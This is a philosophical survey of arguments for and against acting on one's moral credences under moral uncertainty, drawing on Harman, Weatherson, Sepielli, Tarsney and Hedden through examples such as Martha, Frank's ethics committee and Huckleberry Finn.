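Harman (2015) separates the first two claims in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty* with the example of Bill, who thinks an act may be deeply wrong but doesn't care about morality. The claim about means doesn't apply to Bill, because he doesn't aim to do good. But the uncertaintists Harman criticises still think he ought to avoid the act, so they are making a moral claim.

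### The comparison with factual risk

The usual case for uncertaintism compares moral risks with factual ones. In Weatherson's examples, Carla has a powder that may be arsenic, Martha has a slight doubt about eating meat, and Agnes, who is twelve weeks pregnant, is almost sure that an abortion is permissible. Each has another option that she is certain is permissible. If a small doubt is enough to make it wrong for Carla to use the powder, it seems it should be enough to make Martha's and Agnes's acts wrong too. Harman compares this kind of caution to buying fire insurance, which is reasonable even for people who don't expect a fire.

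Weatherson first attacks the simplest principle that would support the comparison, that it is wrong to choose an option that might be wrong when another is certainly permissible. Suppose Martha is certain of this principle and knows her own beliefs. She slightly doubts that eating meat is permissible, and she could eat tofu instead, so the principle implies that eating meat is wrong. She should then be certain that it is wrong, rather than almost sure that it is permissible. Nobody who accepted the principle could have a moderate doubt about such a question, which is absurd.

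The response avoids this problem as long as it separates objective from subjective evaluation. Hero's credences are about whether telling is objectively good, and the conclusion is about what she subjectively should do. If she inferred from her credences that B was objectively good and A was not, she would have to change those credences to 1 and 0, and she would be in Martha's position.

Weatherson's main argument uses a second set of pairs, about people's own welfare. Ricky is baking a cake for himself and would be irrational to add syrup that might be arsenic. Bruce is nearly certain that welfare consists of health, happiness and friendship, but he worries slightly that "higher" pleasures, such as looking at paintings, may count for more. He can go to a gallery or play video games with friends, and he will enjoy the games more. He chooses the games, and in the example his theory of welfare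 is correct.

| | Doubt about a fact | Doubt about what matters |
|---|---|---|
| Own welfare | Ricky | Bruce |
| Morality | Carla | Martha and Agnes |

Weatherson thinks Bruce is perfectly rational, and that Martha and Agnes are more like Bruce than like Carla. It is irrational to risk what makes up your welfare for no gain, but it doesn't follow that it is irrational to risk anything that might, for all you know, be part of your welfare. Likewise, people shouldn't risk harming what has moral value, but they needn't avoid harming everything that might have it.

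However, Ricky could die, while Bruce could lose at most a slightly better evening. A fairer comparison would give Bruce more to lose. If he thought there was a one in ten chance that a life without art is hardly worth living, and he was about to give up art for good to save a little money, most people would probably tell him to think again. Weatherson would have to call this advice mistaken.

Dan Moller gives an example with higher stakes. Frank, the dean of a medical school, can carry out some research using plan A or plan B. All ten members of his ethics committee agree that plan B is permissible, but four think plan A would be a moral catastrophe. Frank chooses plan A because it involves slightly less paperwork. His choice seems terrible. Weatherson replies that a dean has a duty to take his committee seriously, and that the four members probably know something about the effects of plan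 A that Frank doesn't, in which case Frank is running a factual risk.

To remove these complications, Weatherson imagines that Frank and the committee agree about all the effects of both plans, and agree that plan A violates Kant's categorical imperative but passes every other moral test. They disagree only about whether Kant's principle determines what is right. Weatherson thinks the opinions of the four Kantians then shouldn't matter to Frank at all. This is less obvious than he suggests. People who already know all the relevant facts often ask a trusted friend whether it would be right to break a confidence, and this seems sensible.

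Weatherson's position is a form of *normative externalism*, the view that we should judge acts and agents by the correct norms, not by the norms the agent believes correct. He acknowledges that this is hard to combine with his view that moral doubts should affect us differently from factual ones. That difference suggests that moral claims are unlike claims about facts. But if the moral truth matters more than anyone's reasonable beliefs about it, there seem to be moral facts. He thinks the two views are consistent if we don't read much into the word "fact", but he isn't sure that a thoroughgoing moral realist could accept both.

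### Acting on one's own judgement

Another argument for uncertaintism starts from rationality. Philosophers call people *enkratic* if they act as they judge they should, and *akratic* if they act against that judgement. Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, defends an enkratic conception of rationality, on which the rational choice depends on the agent's beliefs about the objective value of the options. This value doesn't depend on the agent's desires, so the conception is opposed to the Humean one and would apply even to Bill.

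Tarsney defends two theses. The weaker is that people who fully and justifiably believe they are morally required to do something have some subjective reason to do it. The stronger is that a partial belief also provides a reason, which becomes stronger as the credence rises. Under the stronger thesis, someone who suspects that eating meat is wrong has some reason to avoid it, and this reason can be decisive if the opposing reasons are weak.

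Even the stronger thesis doesn't establish the response, because it gives an agent reasons on both sides of a moral question without implying that the agent should follow the more probable side. In Tarsney's theory, the agent considers both how probable each moral view is and how strong the reasons would be if it were true. He limits his theses to what is rational and doesn't claim that moral beliefs affect what is right or who deserves praise or blame.

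The best-known counterexample to always acting on one's moral judgement is Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he shouldn't. Weatherson thinks Huckleberry is beyond reproach. But he thinks someone who is almost sure that eating meat is wrong, and eats it anyway for a tastier lunch, is a hypocrite who will give up on morality for a trivial, selfish gain, even if eating meat is permissible. Martha isn't a hypocrite, because having some credence that an act is wrong is different from disvaluing it or believing it to be wrong.

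Weatherson supports this with an example based on one of Lara Buchak's. Annie gets evidence that slightly raises her credence that her brother Jack has done something horrible, but she reasonably values their relationship as much as before. The example illustrates well how credences can change without affecting what a person values. But Annie's doubt is about a factual matter, what Jack did, so the example gives no reason to treat moral doubts differently from factual ones.

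Hedden, in *Does MITE Make Right?*, explains what is wrong with akratic people without supposing that their beliefs determine what they ought to do. On his account, people ought to be such that if they believe they ought to do something, they do it. They can comply by doing the act or by giving up the belief. If the belief is true, they should do the act, and if it is false, they should give up the belief. This works well for someone with a firm moral opinion, but Hero thinks telling the wife is as likely to be good as not, so she has no belief to act on or give up.

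### The charge of fetishism

Weatherson's comparison between Martha and Bruce depends on a claim about their motives. If Bruce went to the gallery, it could only be because he wanted a good life, whatever that is, since the games offer him more of everything he thinks a good life contains. If Martha turned down the steak, it could only be because she wanted to avoid wrongdoing as such, since she doesn't value the cow's interests above her dinner, and in the example she doesn't have to.

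Weatherson finds this motive objectionable and draws on Michael Smith, who wrote in 1994 that good people care directly about things such as honesty, justice and the happiness of their children and friends. Smith called caring only about doing what is right, in the de dicto sense, "a fetish or moral vice". (He was arguing about whether someone can judge an act to be right without being at all motivated to do it.) Weatherson adds that a good person who dives into a river to save a child does so because the child needs help, not because it is the right thing to do.

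He accepts that some cases are awkward for his view. We admire some people who make great sacrifices because they think it is right. He has to say that they are moved by whatever makes the act right, even if they can't say what that is and would describe their motive differently. He also grants that someone can decently avoid an act because it would be cowardly or unfair. Cowardice and unfairness are what philosophers call thick moral properties, which are more specific than rightness and wrongness. But he thinks a small chance of a minor vice is usually easy to outweigh.

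Sepielli replies to the charge in *Moral Uncertainty and Fetishistic Motivation*, first by denying that an uncertain agent must care about rightness as such. If Martha thinks animal suffering might matter, the suffering itself can move her to some extent, just as someone who isn't sure that a shop is open may still drive there. If asked why she isn't eating meat, Martha might well say that eating it could turn out to be wrong. But she would say this to avoid sounding more certain than she is, and it doesn't prove that she cares about wrongness itself. Smith himself later held that the strength of a moral motive depends on both how important the agent thinks the matter is and how confident she is.

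The agent Sepielli describes wants several things that may be good, each in proportion to how likely she thinks it is to be good and how important it would be if it were. This differs from both of the desires we began with. Hero could care about both the wife's home and her friend's trust in this way, and then moral probabilities would matter to her without a separate desire to do whatever is right. Still, something has to change the strength of these desires when her credences change. If it is a standing desire to want what is good, she still has a de dicto desire, but it is about what to want. Sepielli instead says that a rational agent's desires respond to the norm she accepts for dealing with moral doubt.

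He also thinks Weatherson has too narrow a view of thick properties. Martha might want to avoid doing something tantamount to murder, which is much harder to outweigh than cowardice. Similarly, Hero may be afraid of betraying a friend or abandoning his wife, and nobody would call either fear a fetish.

Sepielli's second reply is that even if the motive is concern for rightness as such, it is no worse than the alternatives. Smith was criticising people who care only about rightness, but a person could act directly on the needs of others when she knows what matters, and aim at doing right only when she doesn't. If she ignored her doubts and simply acted, she would be taking what Sepielli calls a leap of faith, which is no better as a motive. Weatherson could answer that a good person wouldn't have these doubts, but that wouldn't show that someone who does have them is wrong to deal with them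 this way.

Finally, Sepielli argues that a bad motive wouldn't show that a norm is false. Someone who saves a child from drowning for the reward money has a poor motive, but people should still save drowning children. The quality of a motive affects how much credit the agent deserves, not what the agent should do. This seems right, and it means the charge of fetishism applies only to the third claim, about whether the agent is good. The other two could be true even if everyone who followed the response had an unattractive motive.

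Sepielli also has an argument for uncertaintism based on moral inquiry. Everyone can agree that people with mistaken moral views have reason to think again. But it seems that people also have reason to think more about a question like the ethics of war just because it is hard and each of several answers may be correct. Similarly, we think medical researchers have reason to keep studying a supplement if nobody has established its health effects, even if they happen to have the right theory about it. Weatherson holds that when people reflect on morality they are usually trying to organise and reconcile their values. Hedden adds that the true moral theory will often require people to reflect, since reflection tends to bring them closer to it. Sepielli thinks the uncertainty itself is sometimes the reason to inquire, but neither of these accounts treats it that way.

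Zoë Johnson King defends the de dicto motive more directly in *Accidentally Doing the Right Thing* (2020). She argues that people moved only by the features that make an act right may do the right thing by accident, because they may not know that those features make it right. In her view, people earn credit for doing right only if they do it deliberately. If she is correct, Hero would deserve less credit for telling the wife out of sympathy alone than Smith's description of good people suggests. But this doesn't commit Hero to the response, since a person can try to do the right thing without choosing the option most likely to be good.

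### Blame for acting on false moral views

Harman targets the third claim, and uses it to attack the second. In her example, Anne gives her dying husband what she has every reason to think is a cure, but it is poison. Anne isn't to blame, because she did what she should have done given what she believed. Harman's general principle is that people are to blame for an act only if they subjectively shouldn't have done it. Suppose uncertaintism is true, and someone is certain of a false moral view. Then:

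1. This person subjectively should do what the false view requires.
2. So this person isn't to blame for doing it.
3. But people who act on false moral views are often to blame.
4. So uncertaintism is false.

Harman supports the third step with two examples of killers. Max works for a Mafia family and sincerely believes that loyalty requires him to kill innocent people when the family's financial interests are at stake. Gail, a gang member, believes that she must avenge a murder by killing a rival gang member who had nothing to do with it. Both know that they are killing innocent people, and Harman thinks this is enough to make them blameworthy.

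Blaming Max and Gail only for forming their beliefs carelessly would leave them blameless for the killings. Harman also thinks that people can reflect on morality as much as anyone could ask and still reach terrible conclusions, because ethics is hard. Requiring their beliefs to be justified doesn't help much either. If people can be justified in believing what others tell them about morality, Max's belief may be justified, yet he is still to blame.

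In Harman's view, people are to blame for acting wrongly when they do so because they don't care enough about what in fact matters. Anne cares about her husband and doesn't know that she is poisoning him, whereas Max knows what he is doing to his victims. On this account, the de dicto desire to do good is no excuse, even if Max feels it strongly.

Weatherson gives a less extreme pair of cases. Hannah takes her spouse to a good restaurant, but the restaurant has received bad supplies and her spouse becomes very ill. Hannibal, a father in the 1950s, saves for his son's education but not his daughter's, because he thinks a father should do this. Both do what is good according to their own beliefs. But when they discover their mistakes, Hannibal should feel guilty and ashamed, while Hannah has no reason to reproach herself.

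This is strong evidence against the third claim. Harman's argument against the second claim depends on the link she assumes between what people subjectively should do and what they are to blame for. Sepielli (2017), in *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting*, questions that link. A norm can be important because it guides people who don't know what is right, even if following it doesn't excuse them. One could then say that Max did what his moral credences favoured, in a sense that matters for guiding decisions, and still blame him.

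Harman also describes a father, Bob, who has promised to teach his daughter Sue to drive. After listening to some conservative speeches, he gives credence 0.1 to the view that teaching a woman to drive is gravely wrong. Harman says Bob should obviously teach her. This counts against rules that consider the stakes, because under them a sufficiently grave wrong would outweigh the other 0.9. The response gives the same verdict as Harman here, since Bob is 90 per cent sure that he should teach Sue. But if more speeches raised his credence in the conservative view to 0.6, the response would require him to refuse, and Sue would have good reason to resent his refusal.

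Sepielli answers that the relevant probabilities are what he calls epistemic probabilities, not Bob's credences. People state epistemic probabilities when they express their confidence ("there's a slight chance that it will rain") instead of reporting it ("I have a slight credence that it will rain"). Sepielli puts the epistemic probability of the view about women at about zero, so he can deny that Bob should refuse.

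This protects Sepielli's norm, but it doesn't help Bob, who will still use his own credence to judge how likely the view is to be true, and will go wrong. It also changes the response, which was about what the agent thinks is more likely to be good. An agent that follows the response may then fail to do even what it subjectively should, because its opinions are too far from the ones it ought to have.

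### Whether there is an "ought" for moral doubt

Harman proposes a view she calls *actualism*. What a person subjectively should do usually depends on her beliefs about the facts and on which moral theory is true, not on her moral beliefs. If telling the wife is right, Hero should tell her, even with a credence of only 0.5 that this is right. Harman makes an exception for moral opinions that are evidence about facts. If a trusted adviser with sound moral views says that pressing a button may be gravely wrong, this is a reason to think the button may kill someone. But in the gambling example everyone already knows the facts, so the exception doesn't apply.

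Hedden reaches a similar conclusion by asking why anyone needs a subjective "ought" in addition to an objective one. Suppose you give a friend with a headache some pills that turn out to be rat poison. Hedden lists three reasons for saying that, in one sense, you did what you ought to have done: you had no way of knowing what the pills were, you needed guidance you could use, and your ignorance excuses you. He doubts that these reasons support a further, "super-subjective" ought that also depends on moral uncertainty.

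His first point is that moral truths are plausibly *a priori*, or discoverable by reasoning alone. If so, they are never wholly out of reach, whereas the contents of the pills may be. But the same is true of mathematics, and MacAskill and Ord's bettor should still go by credences about the digits of π if there isn't time to calculate them. Hero may likewise have to decide before she can settle the ethics of confidences.

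Hedden says that ordinary moral and epistemic reasons can explain why an uncertain person should think harder. He thinks a special ought would be needed only to tell people how to hedge, and he considers the desire to hedge fetishistic, though not every wish to reflect on what is right. His argument about guidance therefore depends on the charge of fetishism, which Sepielli has largely answered.

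Hedden is more convincing about excuses. Even if moral ignorance sometimes excuses people, there needn't be a sense in which they ought to have acted as they did. A brutal upbringing may partly excuse a man's violence, but nobody concludes that he ought, in some sense, to have been violent. So even if Hero would be blameless for talking privately with the gambler, it wouldn't follow that she ought to do so. Hedden calls his overall case tentative.

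Sepielli thinks such an ought is useful. An agent that wants to do what it has most objective reason to do, but doesn't know what that is, can't simply decide to do it. It can only decide to make its best try. The agent can use norms that depend on moral probabilities to work out what its best try would be. It can't use actualism for this, because an agent that doesn't know which moral theory is true can't tell what actualism requires.

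Harman replies that what a person ought to believe or do, given only part of what they believe, can be of no interest. Suppose Nora knows that scientists agree the earth is more than 6,000 years old, and also knows that Tom says it isn't. Given only what Tom says, she ought to believe him, but that doesn't matter. Sepielli answers that moral probabilities are not an arbitrary part of an agent's information, since the agent needs them to choose its best try at doing good.

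Harman also objects that thinking an act is right doesn't make it right, even subjectively. Suppose Mary believes that a bad way of reasoning is good. She shouldn't accept a conclusion she reaches by using it, and her confidence in the method doesn't make the conclusion any more reasonable. Sepielli agrees that thinking an act is right doesn't make it right, and distinguishes two standards. An act is right by the first if it is best supported by the true moral theory together with the probabilities of the facts, and right by the second if it is best supported by the probabilities of the moral theories. He doesn't think the two need to be combined into an overall verdict, because agents never have to choose between them. Agents who are sure of a moral theory follow it, and those who aren't can only use the second standard.

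So there does seem to be an ought that depends on moral probabilities, but it is weaker than the second claim requires. It concerns making a good attempt to do what is right, and doesn't compete with what morality actually requires. Someone who says that Hero morally ought to do B, and that this settles what Hero ought to do, needs more argument than Sepielli provides.

### Doubt about the rule

Another of Weatherson's objections to uncertaintists who promise norms that everyone can live by is that people can also doubt the norms for dealing with doubt. He imagines an agent with credences in three moral theories, X, Y and Z, who considers three options. A negative value means that the theory forbids the option.

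| Option | X (0.5) | Y (0.1) | Z (0.4) | Probability of being permissible | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | −20 | 0.6 | −8 |
| Second | 0 | −30 | −10 | 0.5 | −7 |
| Third | −1 | −5 | 0 | 0.4 | −1 |

Weatherson gives the last expected value as −2, but this doesn't affect the ranking. If "good" means "permissible", the first option is best under the response and the third is worst. The rule of maximising expected value reverses this ranking. The agent can't decide between the rules, so she chooses the second option, because neither rule ranks it last. The option that is actually right is a fourth one, which she thinks is horrible.

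Any theory that evaluates this agent will apply a standard that she doesn't fully accept. Weatherson concludes that every theorist has to be an externalist about something, and that externalism about what really matters is better than externalism about a technical rule for handling uncertainty.

Sepielli believes that agents can often avoid the regress in practice. Suppose someone is unsure whether to follow the more probable moral theory or hedge between theories, but thinks hedging is much more likely to be right. If she deals with this second doubt by following the more probable rule, she will hedge between the theories. She will also do so if she hedges between the two rules, provided about as much is at stake on each. She can therefore choose an act without becoming certain of any rule. This won't always work, as Weatherson's agent shows.

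Tarsney accepts that some norm must apply to agents whatever they believe, and argues that it should be the enkratic principle. Stopping there is reasonable, since a principle of rationality needn't compete with the moral truth. But it means that an agent's own credences can't settle everything, and a defender of the response has to accept this too.

### The claim about means

None of the arguments about fetishism, blame or the moral ought refutes the first claim. Suppose Max has a strong de dicto desire to do what is right. Given his moral certainty, killing is the best way he can see to satisfy that desire. We can accept this and still say that he ought not to kill and is to blame if he does. The regress is more of a problem, because an agent that doubts the response itself may not know which option is the best means to doing good.

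This modest claim applies only to an agent with the de dicto desire to do whatever is right, and few people have only that desire. Hero may have it and also care directly about the wife. If her credences favour a private talk but her concern for the wife makes her want to tell, the response shows which act better serves the de dicto desire, but not which desire she should follow. Huckleberry Finn had to choose between his moral opinions and his concern for Jim, and it is good that he didn't follow his opinions.
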